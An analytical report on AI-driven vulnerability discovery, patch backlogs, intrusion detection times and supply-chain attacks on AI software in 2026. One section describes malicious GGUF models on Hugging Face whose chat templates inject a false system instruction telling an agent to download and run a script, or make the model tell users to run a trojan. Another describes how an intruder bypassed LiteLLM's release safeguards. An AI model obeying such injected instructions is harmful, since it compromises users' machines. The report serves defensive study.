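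The teams patched about 80% of the inserted flaws they found. But a contest patch only has to pass the organisers' checks. No maintainer (the person or group responsible for a program) has to accept it, and no one has to install it.

A British pilot produced similar evidence on cost. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that nine government organisations used AI for a month to examine their own public code, and found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each. They fixed all the critical ones. Checking the results cost more than the model charges, because agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. AISI had the same experience on its own platform. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to work out which reports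 mattered.

The largest programme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser.

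In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing them before people have installed the fixes would help attackers. If Schneier is right about the other models, attackers could find flaws just as well without access to Mythos Preview. The British pilot gives him some support, since its organisers concluded that many leading models scan code about equally well when set up properly.

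### From discovery to an installed fix

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The model built a working attack that could forge certificates, making a fake bank website look genuine. Anthropic usually has an outside security firm reproduce a flaw, judge its severity, check for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. The maintainers have since released a fix, but wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to include the new version in an update, and the devices' owners have to install it.

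Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these stages. They cover open-source software and flaws of every severity, as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
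| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released patch | 629 |
| Installed by users | not counted |

The largest queue is at the first step done by people, where about 28,000 possible flaws are waiting for someone to review them or send them on. Another 4,000 or so have passed review without being reported, though some are duplicates or flaws that maintainers wouldn't fix. Anthropic has tried to shorten the review queue by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to them.

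The backlog of reported flaws awaiting patches is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May, leaving 1,499 unpatched. By November, 4,458 were unpatched. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

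In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. That window now explains the low number of patches less well, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months. Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average covered only the 75 of 530 that maintainers had patched by then, so it left out flaws that were taking longer to fix.

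The patched figure is disputed. VulnCheck, a security vendor, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, up from 202 in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger covers nearly as many reported flaws as the table, so the two counts probably differ because of different rules for what is fixed. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the ledger's 7,349.

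Some unpatched reports don't describe security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He judged that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as low in severity. The security firms' 94% confirmation rate is much higher, partly because they count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Maintainers therefore have to read some queued reports that they should reject.

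Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says patching was faster than for open-source code largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Why faster discovery can leave defenders worse off

Releasing a fix for a flaw exposes customers who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found at least one operation in which AI turns a new patch into a working attack with no human involved.

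If fixes arrive at a steady rate, the average number of publicly known flaws still open on a company's systems is

open flaws = fixes released per month × months taken to install each one

Microsoft released about 100 security fixes a month in 2025. In October 2026 it released more than 1,400, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), and in November nearly 1,100. A customer who used every affected product and took a month to install each fix would have had about 100 known flaws unpatched at a time in 2025, and would have about 1,100 at November's rate. To get back to 100, the customer would have to install each fix in under three days, which leaves little time to test whether it breaks anything.

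The danger depends on how many flaws attackers use as well as how many are open. Hackaday noted in November that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. If attackers can use only a few hundred flaws a year, a tenfold rise in fixes may do little harm, and customers can start with the fixes for flaws on the list. But the list includes only flaws that somebody noticed being attacked. It also reflects a time when building an attack took skilled people, and AI now makes that work easier.

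Faster discovery also has the lasting benefit that Garfinkel and Dafoe described, especially if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. There is now some evidence that they do. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen AI find a flaw that a different researcher then found independently. Such overlap makes fixing a flaw more useful and delaying the fix more dangerous. In response, the OpenSSH team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

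Even a fast patch can leave most of the work undone. In November 2026, researchers disclosed a Java flaw known as Java4Shell early because details had leaked. Oracle and the open-source Java developers released fixes that afternoon. But customers had to replace the Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs, wherever they had a copy, including inside packaged applications. Hackaday pointed out that scanners that check a program's components wouldn't find it. A company without a good inventory could take far longer to locate its copies than the developers took to publish the fix.

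Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. This shortens the wait, but the customer bears the risk that a patch breaks something. In the attack-and-defence contest, AI defenders patched a flaw 25 times but kept the service fully available in only 11 of those cases. Those agents were older and worked under time pressure, so Canonical's patches may well be better, but a company that installs them early still needs a quick way to remove them.

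## What records of real attacks show about speed of detection

Investigators of a real break-in have to work out from the remaining traces when the attack began and whether anyone noticed it, whereas the organisers of a trial already know. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, investigates intrusions for clients and has published a yearly report on them since 2010. Its main measure of detection speed is the median dwell time.

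### Dwell time since 2011

| Year | Median dwell time in Mandiant's cases |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days |
| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2016 | 99 days |
| 2017 | 101 days |
| 2018 | 78 days |
| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

SecurityWeek gives the figures for 2011 and 2018, and Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives the one for 2015. The rest come from Mandiant and Google.

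Better monitoring explains only part of the fall from over a year to two weeks. In its coverage of the 2018 figures, SecurityWeek noted that attacks victims notice quickly had also become more common. Ransomware attackers, for example, have to tell the victim about the attack to get paid. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attackers were the first to inform the victim in 14% of all cases in 2025 and in 44% of ransomware cases. These cases can bring the median down even though the victim's monitoring failed.

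Among intrusions that the victims found themselves, the median time to detection fell from 57.5 days in 2017 to 50.5 days in 2018, as Intelligent CIO reported, and to nine days in 2025, according to an article on Longform. This is the best evidence in the series that defenders have become faster, but it is imperfect because a company whose files suddenly stop opening may find the intrusion without any monitoring.

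In 2025, the median time to detection was 25 days when an outsider such as the police or a security firm told the victim, 16 days longer than when victims found the intrusion themselves. Better monitoring wouldn't necessarily save a company those 16 days, because outsiders mostly report intrusions that victims have missed, and those are probably harder to find. Victims were the first to notice in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, while the outsiders' share fell from 43% to 34%.

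The median rose from 10 days to 11 in 2024, which Mandiant (2025) wrongly called the first increase since the reports began. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) had reported a rise from 99 days to 101. The 2025 rise of about 27% was therefore at least the third, and the largest of these three in proportion.

Mandiant has given two explanations for the rise. The main report points to the number of cases involving espionage or North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both groups want to stay hidden for a long time, and each stayed hidden for a median of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant tracked in 2025, up from 8%. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the blog post that introduced the report, attributes the rise to attackers' growing skill at evading defences.

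The first explanation would mean that defenders faced harder cases, and the second that they were doing worse on the same kind of case. The increase in intrusions that victims detected on their own fits the first explanation better. The second has some support too, because spies increasingly hide in routers and other network equipment that can't run standard detection software. One backdoor used this way, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Publishing yearly medians for each type of attacker would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

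Long intrusions are also hard to date. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so an investigator who arrives a year after the break-in may find no record of how the intruder got in. If the investigator counts from the earliest surviving trace, they will underestimate the dwell time.

### How better detection can raise the median

Dwell time figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, so an intruder who is never found doesn't affect the median, however long the intrusion lasts. A defender who starts finding old intrusions can therefore appear to be getting slower.

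| | Dwell times of discovered intrusions, in days | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 60, 100 | 10 |
| Second year | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 15 |

In the second year, the defenders find nine intrusions like those of the first year in half the time, along with four old ones that everyone had missed. The median detection time has risen by half, even though the defenders have improved in every way.

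Something similar happened in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2017, when Mandiant's median for the region rose from 106 days to 175. Mandiant attributed the rise to police programmes for notifying victims, which ITWeb reported had uncovered attacks that began long before. A senior Mandiant executive told Bisson (2018) he was disappointed by the increase but it wasn't all bad news. In the Asia-Pacific region, the median rose even more, from 172 days to 489.

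The median can also fall without any improvement in detection. If four ransomware gangs had announced themselves after two days in the first year of the example, the median would have been 6 days instead of 10.

The medians also depend on which cases a firm investigates. In 2018, Mandiant suggested that organisations which fail to notice an intrusion are unlikely to feel confident about investigating it alone. If so, its clients include more of the organisations that missed something, and companies that catch an intruder within an hour may never hire Mandiant. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* gives a median of under 24 hours for the security company Secureworks, down from 4.5 days a year earlier. The gap between that figure and Mandiant's two weeks comes at least partly from the kinds of attack each firm investigates.

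### Two clocks for the attackers

Mandiant also measures how fast attackers move. Often one criminal group breaks in, perhaps through a fake browser update, and another uses that access to steal data or demand a ransom. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Most of that change seems to come from how the groups do business. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets. Now it often works directly with a partner and installs the partner's tools during the original break-in. The 22 seconds measure the time until the second group can get in, and Mandiant notes that this group may then wait before acting. The figure also covers only intrusions that involve a hand-off. In 2025, attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 10% of all intrusions and 30% of ransomware attacks.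 The ransomware share was double that of 2024.

Defenders used to have several hours before a minor infection was likely to become serious, but they can no longer count on that. Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. That will be hard for a team that already has more alerts than it can check, because marking them all urgent doesn't help it find the real ones. The advice is more practical for companies that can isolate a suspicious computer automatically and reconnect it easily if the alarm was false.

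The other measure is the mean time to exploit, which is the average number of days from when a supplier releases a patch for a software flaw to when attackers first use the flaw. Mandiant estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, so on average attackers started a week before the patch came out. Kutscher concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. That may well be true, but a few very early attacks could produce the same mean. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is then minus seven days, although defenders had 10 days to install nine of the ten patches. The median, or the share of flaws that attackers used before the patch, would be more informative.

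The three figures measure different things, so one cannot conclude from the 22 seconds and the 14 days that attackers are tens of thousands of times faster.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it covers | Average used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | An intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion | All investigated intrusions | Median |
| Hand-off time | The first group gets in | The second group has access | Intrusions passed between groups | Median |
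| Time to exploit | The supplier releases a fix | Attackers first use the flaw | Flaws known to have been exploited | Mean |

None of the three shows how long the attacker takes to do serious harm, or how long the defender takes to remove the attacker after an alarm. A fair comparison would need both times for the same intrusions. The Secureworks data come closer. Attackers launched the ransomware within 24 hours of getting in in more than half of cases, and within five hours in 10% of cases. A company that takes nine days to notice an intruder would be far too late to stop most of these attacks, but might still be in time to stop a spy who plans to stay for months.

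These figures cover company networks in general. They are relevant to AI deployments, which run on the same kinds of server and account, but they don't measure attacks on the model itself. Kutscher mentions prompt injection only as a technique that Mandiant's own testers use. Mandiant did find malware that used AI, including QUIETVAULT, which looked for AI command-line tools on infected machines and used them to search for stored credentials. But Mandiant didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures. Its cases end in December 2025, before Mythos Preview and the other models that did so well in the 2026 trials.

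### Searching 3.27 million repositories

AI supply chains have no equivalent of Mandiant's series, but researchers can search a public repository and count what they find. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the largest such search. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, from two accounts.

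All five held GGUF files, a format for models that people run on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. Users normally don't see that text, so an attacker who edits the template can add instructions to the text unnoticed.

One account, Mir2k, had placed a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software ignores. The program could steal passwords and give an attacker control of the computer. Loading the model didn't start the program, but the attacker later changed the template so that the model would begin each answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the program. The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents with a form of prompt injection delivered inside the model file. When the user's message contained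 a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script.

The attackers and defenders both moved quickly. Faisal (2026) reconstructed the dates in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid uploads its three models |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads its two models with harmless templates |
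| 26 | Mir2k makes its templates malicious; Malspark runs its scan |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings |
| By 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

The models were therefore online for about a week at most. They were caught this quickly largely because one outside researcher happened to scan the site on the day Mir2k set its trap. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

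The response lag looks much worse than the dwell time. Düzgün notes that Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, 16 months earlier. Defenders had plenty of warning about half of this method, but the usual scanners missed it when criminals used it.

The number of infected computers could be a small fraction of the 2,428 downloads, and nobody has published a count. Düzgün's post has "2400+ victims" in its title, but the post explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would start it. Infection also required the user to run the command, or to have given an agent permission to run commands. Faisal cites a later check that found 2,807 downloads.

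Download counts can also be faked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that a malicious copy of an OpenAI release gained 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours in May 2026. The researchers who found it thought the number was almost certainly inflated.

### What the scan could not have found

Five cases in 3,273,389 Hugging Face repositories is about one in 650,000, but this understates the rate for this kind of attack because only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Among those, the rate is about one in 45,000. Both figures count only what the scanner was built to recognise.

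Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, checks for suspicious templates and for data hidden in parts of the file that don't belong to the model. It can keep false alarms low because a GGUF header fixes exactly where the weights end, so anything after that point is extra. At a base rate of one in 45,000, a less exact test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the GGUF repositories would have raised about 226 false alarms to find these five.

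The tool doesn't test what the weights have learned, and it leaves them unchanged when it cleans a file, so a trained-in backdoor would remain. An attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone compresses it into a GGUF file. The scan therefore provides no evidence of how many models on the site contain the kind of backdoor described earlier.

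It also shows the site on only one day, so it leaves out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed and any that an attacker filled a day later. Mir2k had created 12 more repositories, named in anticipation of new model releases, but a scanner would have found nothing in them because they were still empty.

Disabling a repository does not remove copies hosted on other sites or files that people have already downloaded. One of timdedid's models was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that the Ollama copy's checksum matched that of the malicious file.

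Within days of the scan, the security firm JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces leading visitors to password-stealing malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Spaces are small applications that run in a browser. These ones used Hugging Face's good name to attract people looking for game cheats, and had little to do with AI supply chains. But the count of five malicious repositories, taken alone, would greatly understate how much criminals were using the site.

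### Why counts of attacks disagree

*Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates, found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700. That is almost six times Malspark's rate for GGUF repositories. Hugging Face may have removed some of the 24 before November. The audits may also define "malicious" differently, because Canary looks for templates that suppress content or secretly change what the model says, as well as those that spread malware. The audit is undated and described on the website of the people who built the tool, so their claim of no false positives deserves some caution.

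The number of models to search is also growing. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, an earlier survey of these templates, counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Malspark's total in November was about 44% higher, though the counting methods may differ slightly.

Counts from package registries have the same problem. PyPI's administrators were removing malicious packages at a rate of roughly 1,000 a year in 2022, while the detector that Montaruli and colleagues described in 2025 found them at a rate of roughly 900 a year. The difference doesn't show that attacks fell, because the first figure counts packages that people reported and administrators removed, while the second counts packages that one scanner caught at one setting.

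A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. If attackers upload 1,000 malicious packages every year and a registry improves its detection from 30% to 60%, the yearly count doubles from 300 to 600 while the danger falls. To tell whether a rise came from better detection or more attacks, a registry could run the same scanner on random samples of old and new uploads. The scanner would still miss the kinds of attack it can't recognise, but those would be the same for both samples.

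### How long malicious uploads last

The time from upload to removal is more useful than a count of malicious files, because it limits how many people can download each one. On Hugging Face, that time has varied widely. Two malicious pickle models found in early 2025 had apparently been there for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The site's scanner had missed them because their files were deliberately damaged, and Hugging Face then improved the scanner. The models looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign, which may be one reason nobody had complained about them.

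The five models of November 2026 stayed up for about a week. That is weak evidence of progress, because these are a handful of cases that outsiders happened to find. As with dwell time, any average leaves out uploads that are still undiscovered. On PyPI, an average calculated before November 2024 would have missed the package that stole cloud credentials for more than three and a half years.

A campaign can also outlast the individual uploads. Attackers had been spreading malicious copies of popular add-ons for AI coding assistants since July 2026, and researchers still counted 487 infected public repositories on 26 November, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. Three automated security services had checked and passed one of these copies.

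Some attackers plan for removal. An Android malware campaign that used Hugging Face for storage reappeared in a new repository under another name as soon as the first was shut down, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. JFrog's researchers think the people behind the game-cheat pages expect each batch to last only a couple of days and prepare the next one while it is up. In the November wave, they created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours. If Hugging Face removed every such page after two days and the attackers posted a new batch every two days, the average lifetime of a page would look excellent, but there would always be a working page. To shorten the response lag, the site would have to stop the accounts from creating the pages. JFrog found only 175 accounts behind the 3,501 Spaces, and most of those accounts had existed since the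 previous year.

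## Incidents reconstructed: how compromises of AI software and services were noticed

The best evidence of how a particular attack was noticed comes from the accounts that victims and outside investigators write afterwards, because yearly medians and scan counts don't show this. Some of the fullest accounts concern LiteLLM, a free Python package that attackers compromised twice in 2026.

LiteLLM lets an application use AI models from many suppliers through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes on all their requests to AI models. A gateway stores the keys to each supplier's service, so one break-in can expose many keys. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

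### A crash gave away the March attack

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's build system ran to check software for security flaws. On 19 March, attackers replaced a Trivy component with a version that stole credentials, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this reached their company. They hadn't fixed which version of Trivy the build system used. Every step of the build also shared one environment, so Trivy could read the permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM even though it didn't need them.

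At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and a second one soon afterwards. They did not change the public source code, so a reviewer reading it would not have found the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware searched for, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers. The malware sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

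The first known sign of the LiteLLM compromise was a crash on one user's computer. The second compromised version ran its malware every time Python started, and the malware started Python itself, so copies multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, which were spreading on Reddit and Hacker News within an hour. Snyk considers the loop an unintended side effect. Without it, the attackers might have stolen credentials for much longer before anyone investigated.

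The attackers also interfered with the warning. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how they used a compromised account on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code, to close the public report about the malware. They also defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories and made 70 private ones public. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* adds that dozens of comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" appeared under the warning within seconds of each other, apparently from bots. Open-source projects often post warnings on the same site where they develop their code, so an attacker who takes over the project can disrupt the warnings too.

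Accounts of how long the packages stayed available differ by a factor of more than four. LiteLLM says it was about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked installation. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours, and Pluto Security about three. In its notice, LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the malicious versions. A company checking whether it was exposed should use the widest window, ending at 16:00, because missing a compromise could do far more harm than replacing keys unnecessarily.

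### An unrevoked key led to the October attack

The October attack began with a key that LiteLLM had published by accident. Jensen and Wang, who work for LiteLLM, reconstructed the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). The table adds some exact times from Help Net Security. Docker images package a program with everything it needs to run.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
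|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM publishes a master key by mistake, and soon removes the file but doesn't revoke the key |
| 10 October | An intruder uses the key and steals a GitHub token with an owner's powers |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The malicious release reaches PyPI |
| 21 October, 11:46 | Infected Docker images go online |
| 21 October, shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI has frozen the release |
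| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the last infected Docker images |
| 23 October | LiteLLM publishes its account of the cause |

The key gave access to an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. For this, the platform needed a GitHub token, a stored credential that stands in for a person's login. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. GitHub didn't ask for a second check, such as a code from a phone, because it issues this kind of token after that check. The intruder then used LiteLLM's automated build jobs to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

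The repository that controls LiteLLM's releases had strict approval rules, which once stopped the intruder from making the repository package code from a malicious copy of the project. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Jensen and Wang describe this as the "noisier approach", but LiteLLM evidently didn't notice it, since it learned of the attack only after the release was out.

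The remaining safeguard normally required a special account, tied to one device in LiteLLM's office, to approve each release. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The intruder started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang accept that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the safeguard anyway, but they think the intruder chose not to because that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

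The release system then built and signed the malware as if it were a normal version. Help Net Security reports that the build record for the Docker image listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", when the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". Anyone who checked the image's recorded source as well as its signature could have noticed the extra hyphen.

### Outside scanners may have seen it first

LiteLLM took about 80 minutes to learn of the release. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies had spotted it within six minutes. That figure comes from a news site, not from the companies, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible for a package that many scanners monitor. If it is right, most of the delay came after detection, in getting the information to the people who could act on it.

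The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company Wiz that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times before PyPI quarantined it at 13:20. If the downloads came at a steady rate of about 485 a minute, a quarantine after six minutes would have limited the total to about 3,000. Downloads overstate the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times, but the earlier quarantine would have reduced both by a similar proportion.

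A registry could save much of that time by automatically quarantining a release once several trusted scanners have flagged it. Requiring several to agree would reduce false alarms, though by less if the scanners all look for the same things. The registry could also reverse a mistaken quarantine quickly. Mistakes would be most disruptive for the most popular packages, interrupting thousands of builds, but early quarantine would also be most useful for those packages.

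Customers can get some of the same benefit by waiting. A company that installed new versions only after they had been public for a day would have avoided both malicious sets of LiteLLM packages. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned such a waiting period for LiteLLM's own build system. Waiting works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime. In March the first sign came from a user who had installed the new version, so if everyone had waited, the warning would have had to come from a scanner. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so a company that uses one needs a way to make exceptions.

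### Was the second response faster?

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| From release to quarantine on PyPI | 40 minutes to 3 hours | About 100 minutes |
| From release to removal of every official copy | Up to 5 hours 21 minutes | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| From theft of LiteLLM's credentials to release | At most 5 days | 11 days |

The October quarantine took more than twice as long as the March one by LiteLLM's own figure for March, but little more than half as long by Pluto Security's. The complete clean-up was faster in October, although LiteLLM also had to remove Docker images. Jensen and Wang say the images took longest because the company had to wake the people with access to them. Both malicious releases appeared at around 4 a.m. Pacific time. The timing could be chance, but a small company with no night shift is easier to attack at that hour.

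The March attack was also easier to notice because its malware crashed computers, a mistake the October attackers seem to have avoided. Similar quarantine times might therefore mean that defenders had improved, but two cases aren't enough to tell.

LiteLLM's response to the stolen credentials was more thorough the second time. After the March attack, it replaced the keys it thought the attackers had reached and others close to them. In October, it removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation while it investigated. *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), published by The Hacker News that same day, quotes Jensen as saying LiteLLM had revoked all tokens involved in the attack. Two days later, the company was replacing every credential for its internal systems, whether or not it had evidence of theft.

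### Why the same project fell twice

The changes LiteLLM made after the March attack closed the route the attackers had used. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private repository for releases, signed images and an approval account tied to an office laptop. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives a build service short-lived permission to publish, so there is no permanent password to steal.

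The October intruder entered through an experimental project that had little to do with releases, and took over people's accounts rather than obtaining a publishing password. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's half-built wall, which an attacker can walk around. But the underlying mistake was similar to the one in March, when a scanner could read permanent publishing passwords it didn't need. This time, an experimental platform held a long-lasting token with far more access than its job required. LiteLLM had fixed this weakness in its release system but had not found it elsewhere.

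The second group may have used something stolen in the first attack, but nobody had established a link between the two by late October, according to the consulting firm Ankura (2026). Jensen and Wang's account doesn't depend on a link, because LiteLLM published the master key two months after the March attack.

The extra protection in LiteLLM's release system made the attack visible by forcing the intruder to switch off approval rules, a rare event with few innocent explanations. Apparently, nobody was watching for that change. Attacks are rare, but an automatic alert to a second person would also have produced very few false alarms.

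Lohn's argument about many-step intrusions looks weaker in this incident than in theory. Over 11 days, the intruder logged in to the platform, ran build jobs to collect secrets, searched other internal systems for keys and disabled the release rules. Each step gave LiteLLM a chance to notice, but all of them used valid credentials, so any detector that trusted a valid login would have missed every one.

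### What removal leaves behind

After the March packages were removed from PyPI, the attackers still had everything the malware had sent them. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in that attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco. The archive shows how much attackers can collect in 40 minutes, or even three hours, though a domain's presence in it doesn't prove that they broke into the company.

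Corgea (2026), a security vendor, points out that the March malware ran whenever Python started, so infected computers may have kept leaking secrets after PyPI removed the packages. For the October incident, IT-Administrator relays LiteLLM's advice not to begin checking for the malware with Python's own installer, since starting Python would run the malware again.

Within about four and a half hours, the October attackers were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of reporting by The Record. Wiz connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at a victim's expense. A company that saw the news the next morning was too late to prevent the first attempts.

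It helps to separate two delays here. Faster removal reduces the number of computers that install the malware. Only faster revocation shortens the time during which the attacker can use what it stole from each of them. A rough measure of the total is

exposure = number of infected installations × average time until the owner revokes the stolen keys

Suppose every download infects one computer. If a registry removes a package after 3,000 downloads and the owners take 14 days on average to revoke their keys, the total exposure is 42,000 computer-days. If the registry is slower and there are 49,000 downloads, but owners revoke their keys within four hours, the total is about 8,200 computer-days, or a fifth as much. Attackers don't use keys at a steady rate, and may try the most valuable ones within hours, so the first hours matter more than they do in this calculation.

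LiteLLM's mistake in May was a small version of the same problem. The company quickly removed the file that contained the key, and it put the key on a list to revoke. But the key still worked 136 days later, when somebody used it.

Removal can sometimes contain part of an attack, however, if the malware depends on a central service. The October package also installed a backdoor on Linux and Mac computers that checked a GitHub page every hour for the location of further code. Ankura reports that researchers saw only test values on that page before GitHub removed it. Removing the page cut that channel for every infected computer at once, including those whose owners didn't know they were infected. Such a takedown can't invalidate keys that an attacker has already copied.

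Credentials that expire automatically come closest to an equivalent. If a token expires after an hour, an attacker who steals it can't use it for longer than that, even if the owner never discovers the theft. However, the October attackers would still have had time to test many of the keys they took.

### Outsiders noticed the bad packages and models

The Mini Shai-Hulud worm hit far more packages than the LiteLLM attacks. By the time Aikido Security discovered it on 11 May 2026, it had published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral AI. The TanStack releases that carried valid attestations also came from this worm.

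LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was not affected by this attack. LiteLLM (2026) explained that its software sends requests to Mistral directly and never loads Mistral's package. This left it with one less component to trust, so it didn't need to detect the compromise. Companies can't write all their software themselves, but they can ask whether a package saves enough work to justify the risk and the monitoring.

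Fast removal matters even more for a worm, because a malicious package that steals publishing credentials can use them to infect other packages, which can then infect more. If defenders remove the packages but don't revoke the stolen credentials, the attackers can publish again.

In October 2026, defenders detected a compromise of the Tensorlake package about 11 minutes after release. This and the six minutes reported for LiteLLM suggest that scanners can now spot some kinds of malicious code in popular packages within minutes. Both cases are successes, so they don't show how many compromised packages the scanners missed that month.

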